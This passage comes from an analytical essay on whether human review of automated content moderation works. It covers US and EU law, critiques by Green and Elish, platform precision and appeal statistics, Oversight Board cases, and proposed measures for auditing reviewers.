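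In her concurring opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave the tool to determine what that means. If not, human involvement could give American platforms stronger constitutional protection. They would then have a legal reason to keep people in charge of at least the policy, which is almost the opposite of the European approach.

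Some rules push platforms towards automation. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and it doesn't require anyone to hear from the person who posted the image. In the EU, platforms generally have to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. Both deadlines are easier to defend than slow review, but they leave less time to notice a mistaken request or order.

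States have set stricter requirements outside content moderation. California's regulations on automated decisions cover areas such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare, and companies must comply with most of them from January 2027. For human involvement to count, the person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations could cover a platform's use of an automated tool to dismiss a moderator, but not its removal of a user's post.

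### What if people can't do the job?

All these laws assume that a suitable person with enough authority can correct a model. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He studied 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some preserve officials' discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input, for example by giving officials explanations of the output.

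Green's argument begins with evidence that people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad and may add their own bias when they override it. Training and explanations haven't reliably solved these problems. If people can't do what the policy requires, it doesn't protect anyone from the algorithm's mistakes.

He argues that such a policy can make matters worse. An agency may want to use an algorithm that is too inaccurate or controversial to run alone. If the agency adds an official who can override the algorithm, it appears to have dealt with these problems and can go ahead. Without the oversight policy, it might have had to improve the algorithm or do without it.

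In the earlier example of 1,000 escalated posts, the platform can truthfully say that a person decided every case, even though reviewers left 180 of the model's 300 mistakes uncorrected.

Those 180 mistakes now have a reviewer's name attached. Madeleine Clare Elish describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

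One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Official investigators found serious faults in the design and training, yet many accounts attributed the accident to human error. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take over within seconds in a confusing situation, and automation had left them with little practice flying manually at high altitude.

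Moderators are at similar risk of taking the blame. Engineers choose the model, policy staff write the rule and managers set the quota, but a reviewer makes the last click. If that click removes a famous photograph, the company's simplest explanation is that the reviewer made a mistake.

The law only partly protects reviewers from the consequences of a mistake. Regulators fine the company, not its reviewers, and nobody fined the members of Uber's risk team. But these laws don't stop a contractor from dismissing a moderator for an error that the review screen made likely, even if the moderator isn't legally responsible for it.

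### Replies to Green and Elish

Green would keep people involved, but he proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the plan and approve or reject it before the agency adopts it. A platform could meet the evidence requirement by testing its ordinary reviewers, under their usual time limits, on cases where the model is wrong. If they caught 40% of the errors, the platform would have to report that figure instead of claiming that people are in control.

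This is a strong answer for government algorithms, because an agency that fails the test can usually go back to its old procedure. A large platform has no manual procedure to fall back on, since people can't read every post. It also changes its models and policies so often that a single test before launch would soon be out of date. The requirement would have to apply again after each major change, but only to the types of decision that changed.

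A requirement of public approval is harder to apply to a private company, and governments that could veto a moderation system might use that power against their critics. The DSA is more cautious. It requires very large platforms to assess the risks their moderation systems create for fundamental rights and take measures to reduce them, but it doesn't require approval before they deploy a system.

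Another reply is that the duties should fall on the institution, because individual reviewers often fail. The law could require the company to sample decisions, correct patterns of error and limit workloads, instead of asking one moderator to resist automation bias several hundred times a day. Griffin and Stallman favour a smaller, better-trained and better-paid workforce that examines a selection of cases closely and improves the system. They point out that the DSA contains almost no rules on moderators' pay, working conditions or training, although its complaint system depends on their work.

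Such duties would address part of Elish's concern. If a company had to show that its reviewers had enough time and information, it would be harder to blame a reviewer for a mistake that the schedule made almost inevitable. But an institution can reduce these duties to paperwork, as Uber did with its protocols, so someone has to check what happens in practice.

Neither reply does much to help a user who has wrongly lost an account, because even a well-run system makes mistakes and a falling error rate doesn't undo them. Some people therefore defend human review on grounds other than accuracy. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whose work Griffin and Stallman discuss, list six purposes that a person can serve. These include correcting errors, but also giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people affected and being accountable to them. Evidence that reviewers miss errors doesn't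 refute arguments based on the other purposes.

Griffin and Stallman don't think dignity justifies reviewing every complaint, because a quick look by a badly paid worker on another continent does nothing for anyone's dignity. That seems right about quick looks, but it is a less convincing objection to a review in which the user can explain what happened and someone with the power to change the decision has to respond. Uber's interview with the fourth driver was closer to that kind of review, although he still lost his account and the judgment doesn't show whether Uber was right about the fraud.

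Letting people contest a decision can also make it more accurate, because they have information that neither the model nor the reviewer has. The father whose photos Google reported could have explained that a nurse had asked for them. But this helps only users who complain, and few do. A platform therefore can't cite its appeals process as proof that its automated decisions are accurate. It also can't refuse someone a hearing because its error rate is low.

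## How can outsiders tell whether human review works?

Outsiders checking a platform's error rate have to start with the platform's own figures. Most of these combine the mistakes of software and reviewers, and many are hard to interpret without a second number.

### One mistake in a thousand, or one in ten?

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of them. If the total was 200 billion, that could still mean nearly 200 million mistakes. The percentage is small mainly because Meta removed less than 1% of all items, so it would have stayed below 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

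Meta also published its precision, the share of removals that were correct, which the 0.1% doesn't measure. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people review a sample of the content Meta acted on to check whether it broke the rules. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles disagreements. The measure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions. It also combines removals by software with removals by reviewers, so outsiders can't tell whether Instagram's improvement came from better models, better reviewers or a larger share of easy cases.

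Many of the easy cases are spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says the company acts on hundreds of millions of spam items on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million items for spam with 95% precision and 10 million for violence and incitement with 50% precision. Overall precision would be 93.5%, even though half the removals for violence and incitement were wrong. Meta already measures precision for each type of violation to estimate its total number of mistakes, so it could publish these precision figures alongside the average.

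A quarterly average also conceals short failures, such as the bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. If 9 of every 100 removals are normally wrong, doubling the mistakes would make 18 of every 109 wrong, or about 17%. But if this lasted one day, average precision for the quarter would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. Meta disclosed the bug in March 2026 but didn't say how long it lasted or how many posts it affected.

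In its latest report, Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, but part of the fall could come from its planned switch to AI-assisted measurement.

### Accuracy on which posts?

According to the European Commission, the DSA requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. It doesn't require the same figures for human reviewers. The first reports in a common format, covering the second half of 2025, were due at the end of February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

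*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the reports of eight large platforms. The table gives the scores that five of the platforms reported for their own software. The last column follows from the other three if those all describe the same test cases, but it isn't in the reports.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of test cases that broke a rule |
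|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% at most |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

To get the last column, let *v* be the share of test cases that broke a rule, *P* the precision and *R* the recall. The software misses *v*(1 − *R*) of all cases and wrongly flags *vR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. These add up to the error rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy, so we can solve for *v*.

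The platforms evidently tested their software on very different material. Almost all of TikTok's test cases were violations, perhaps because it tested only posts that someone had already flagged, while nearly all of Facebook's and YouTube's broke no rules. The accuracy scores therefore can't be used to compare platforms. Snapchat's three scores can't all come from the same cases, because together they imply that more than 100% of the cases were violations.

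Software that flagged nothing would have matched YouTube's accuracy of 98.92%. YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% means that its software caught only 15 of every 10,000 violations. This is hard to believe, since YouTube also reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative in six months, so it may have defined recall unusually.

Facebook's 96% precision is for automated tools in the EU, while its global figure of about 91% includes reviewers' decisions. This gap doesn't show that reviewers are less accurate than the software, because reviewers get harder cases and the global figure also includes automated removals in languages that the software may handle badly.

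The DSA requires platforms to break down their figures by every official language of the member states, which should help outsiders assess human review. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, so a figure for Germany combines posts in German with posts in Turkish and Arabic. A platform can follow the rule and still leave out Arabic, because it isn't an official language of any member state.

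### Did a person make the decision?

Platforms also have to send a statement of reasons for each restriction to a public EU database. The eight platforms sent 630 million in the second half of 2025. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes two of the fields, one for whether software detected the content and the other for whether the decision itself was automated.

In principle, the database entries could show outsiders how often people take part in decisions, but they often contradict the platforms' own reports. Facebook and Instagram didn't classify a single decision as fully automated, though their reports describe extensive automation, a discrepancy that *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had noted a year earlier. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, yet almost all of them date from the day the content appeared, a combination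 Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. YouTube reported about 30 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contains only 170,000 of them.

Better data wouldn't show whether human review works, because the database also allows the label "partially automated", which fits both a reviewer who studied the post and one who confirmed the model's suggestion after two seconds. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests what such records preserve, also concludes that a reader can't reconstruct the decision from the database's format. It doesn't describe this as a defect, since the database has to leave out personal data. But anyone who wants to judge the reviewer also needs the post.

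Platforms' own tables can be more informative. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software made 81% of removals of unpaid content in the EU in the first half of 2025 (19.3 million of 23.8 million). Almost half of all removals were for spam, and without them software's share falls to 66%. Software made only 15% of removals for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. So on Facebook, at least before LLMs took over more of the work, people were still making most removals in some of the categories where context matters most. The table doesn't show how well they made those decisions.

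### What can appeals reveal?

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 6,000. It has then reversed 0.6% of all its removals and 30% of those that users appealed. The company can cite the first figure and a critic the second, but neither is the error rate, because nobody rechecked the other 980,000 removals.

If a platform makes 1 million moderation decisions, users might appeal 20,000 of them and the platform might reverse 6,000. The true error rate also depends on how many of the 980,000 unappealed decisions were wrong. If 1% were, the rate is about 1.6%, assuming that the platform decided every appeal correctly. If 9% were, which is roughly Facebook's recent average, the rate is about 9.4%, and appeals corrected only 6,000 of 94,200 mistakes.

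Real figures from the EU are similar to the example. In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This rate is hard to interpret as a test of reviewers, because a high rate could mean either that the first decisions were poor or that the second review was careful. A low rate is also ambiguous, since a platform that rejected every appeal without reading it would have a rate of zero.

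Disputes that go to an outside body avoid this problem, because the platform doesn't judge its own work. In the first half of 2025, such bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. But these figures also depend heavily on the denominator. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions |
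|---|---|
| Saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
| Saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Never received the content, so decided for the user by default | 7,378 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. Counting default decisions as disagreements raises the figure to 88%, and dividing the 1,714 disagreements by all decisions lowers it to 17%. The 59% figure is the most meaningful, but it leaves out nearly three-quarters of the decisions.

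Unreviewed cases matter most for account bans. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. If a platform finds it easier to produce the evidence when a ban was justified, the overturn rate among the unreviewed cases could be much higher.

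The disputes aren't a random sample either, because more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed came from three campaign groups. Their cases can still reveal a specific weakness. One of the groups, the Slovak organisation digiQ, mostly submitted hate speech in Slovak that software had missed or the platform hadn't assessed, and the centre agreed with digiQ in 84% of the cases it could review. However, the centre's decisions aren't binding, and it knows of only a handful of these groups' cases in which the platform followed its recommendation.

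### What the Oversight Board sees

The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta set up to review its moderation, hears very few cases, but it can ask Meta how it reached a decision. Its cases show several ways human review can fail without affecting the statistics.

In a 2022 case, Meta had wrongly added a cartoon to a bank of banned images, so its software removed other people's copies too. The Verge Today reports that 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. The reviewers did very well by that measure, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case, so the software could go on removing an image that reviewers kept restoring.

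In a case from September 2026, there may have been no human reviewer. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) describes a manipulated video that ridiculed a Muslim activist, who had been talking about menstrual health education in the original interview. According to the Board, Meta automatically closed both the report about the video and the appeal.

The Oversight Board's first decision on a banned account, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026), upheld Meta's permanent ban of an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers. The account had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. But Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly, and it acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew.

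The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Many were from people who had lost their own accounts, and some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Because the case was a pilot, the Board set out principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations, although some news reports call them recommendations. Under these principles, platforms should tell users what part automation played in a ban, let them give written reasons for an appeal and prioritise human review in edge cases. Platforms should also publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules, with figures that can be broken down by region and language.

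The Board adds that an appeal isn't effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process again. Written reasons give the second reviewer, whether a person or a model, something new to consider.

In a statement quoted by Westfield (2026), Meta welcomed the decision and pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban. It promised initial responses to the Board's recommendations after a review, which isn't yet a commitment to change anything. Meta had responded to 326 earlier recommendations by the end of 2025, and it says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of them. Outsiders would need separate figures for the two groups, since exploring feasibility can end with a refusal.

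One case also can't show how often Meta wrongly bans people. McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the company disables billions of accounts a year. He accepts that many of these bans are legitimate.

In October 2026, the Board criticised Meta's moderation around elections in the US and Brazil. Meta had temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that the company apologised and blamed automated systems that react to very frequent posts, shares or comments. A protest account is likely to post, share or comment this often when people most want to read it.

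Meta's Cross-Check programme gives prominent accounts an extra human review before the company acts against them. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, the Oversight Board asked why the accounts involved weren't in the programme. The Board also complained that Meta has published no figures that adequately measure how well its enforcement works.

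### Audits, researchers and a voluntary standard

Auditors can examine human reviewers' work more closely than anyone else outside the company, because the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit and give the auditors access to their data. KPMG (2026), itself an audit firm, finds that audit results are steadily improving but content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult. How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditors test. If they check only that a platform has a review procedure and trains its staff, a company like Uber, with its two reviewers and detailed protocols, might pass.

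The DSA also gives approved researchers a right to data, but Trujillo and colleagues cite evidence of substantial obstacles in practice. They cite a proposal to check the public reports and the database against platforms' internal records, which would expose contradictions like YouTube's missing 30 million statements. To find out whether reviewers were right, researchers would also need a random sample of the posts with enough context to judge them.

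Civil-society groups have their own standard, the Santa Clara Principles, relaunched in 2021. Under the principles, companies should use automation against content or accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. According to the text that EFF quotes, this applies whether or not people also review the decisions. So a company can't justify a poor model by adding a reviewer, and Ben Green argues much the same about government algorithms. Companies should also publish how they build human rights and due process into moderation, and give users a clear way to get help. The principles don't define "sufficiently high", so two platforms with very different error rates could both claim to comply.

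In 2026, EFF used the principles to argue that if companies keep relying on automation, their accountability must keep up. It wants software to help moderators instead of replacing them, and human moderators to decide appeals promptly. It also wants companies to regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in less widely spoken languages and in conflict zones, and to hold outside suppliers to the same audit standards. It asks lawmakers to avoid rules that effectively force platforms to automate. Most of this seems sensible, but the audits are of the software, and EFF's list includes no test of whether the human moderators who decide appeals catch the software's mistakes.

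### Testing the reviewer

Outsiders could ask for at least five measures of reviewers' work. All of them can be gamed, by the reviewers or by the platform.

| Measure | What it can show | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers depart from the model | Overrule it at random |
| Errors caught in planted cases | Whether reviewers resist wrong suggestions | Plant obvious errors, or make the tests easy to recognise |
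| Time per decision | Whether a proper review was possible | Leave a case open before clicking |
| Agreement with a blind re-review | Whether a second person reaches the same verdict | Choose easy cases, or reveal the first verdict |
| Results by language | Whether a good average conceals a bad result | Merge small languages, or report by country |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect but also the easiest to misread, because it counts correct and mistaken overrides alike. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases. One team overrules it on 80 of those and on 20 cases where it was right. Another team overrules it on 100 cases chosen at random, which will include about ten of its mistakes. Both teams have an override rate of 10%, but the first leaves 40 wrong decisions and the second about 180. A platform should therefore report separate override rates for cases where the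 model was wrong and cases where it was right.

Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires correct verdicts from another source. In a blind re-review, a second person judges the case without seeing the first verdict or the model's suggestion. Simple agreement between the two can be misleading when most cases have the same answer. If two reviewers each click "remove" on 90% of cases at random, they agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the observed agreement is 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Two people can also agree because they share the same misunderstanding, so some of the second reviewers should be specialists or speakers of the dialect used.

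Outsiders can learn little from the average time per decision, because a few long cases can offset hundreds of hurried ones. It would be more useful to know how many videos reviewers judged in less time than it takes to watch them, excluding those where the violation appears at the start.

Planted cases are the most direct test of whether reviewers correct the model. An outside auditor should choose the cases, because a platform that writes its own tests controls how hard they are. The auditor should also keep the answers and base the cases on mistakes the model has made. With 300 cases in a language, a catch rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Testing all 24 official EU languages would take 7,200 cases, or 120 hours of reviewers' time at a minute each. That is little work for a large platform, although preparing good cases would take the auditor much longer.

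The measures are harder to game together than separately. Random overrides improve the override rate but lower agreement with the re-review. Leaving a case open for a minute doesn't help a reviewer spot a planted error. The auditor also has to set the groups for the language breakdown in advance, so the platform can't later merge a language with a bad result into a larger category.

### Do users want a person to decide?

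Human review could also have value if people more readily accept decisions made by a person, even when those decisions are no more accurate. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, argue from professional experience that unexplained decisions make users feel powerless and resentful. McConnell says that people who have lost their accounts are desperate to find a person who will listen. But both mostly describe people who received no explanation or had no workable appeal, so a clear explanation from software might satisfy some of them.

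*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which US Facebook users saw moderation decisions attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of other users. Participants considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithm or the juries. Since juries also consist of people, participants didn't simply prefer people to machines. Whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it.

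If that holds for real appeals, a satisfaction survey mostly measures who won. A platform could improve its score by reversing more decisions, whether or not they were wrong. A better survey would compare users who lost appeals reviewed by a person with users who lost appeals reviewed by software. It should also cover whether users understood the reason for the decision and had a chance to explain themselves, because a platform can offer both with either kind of review.
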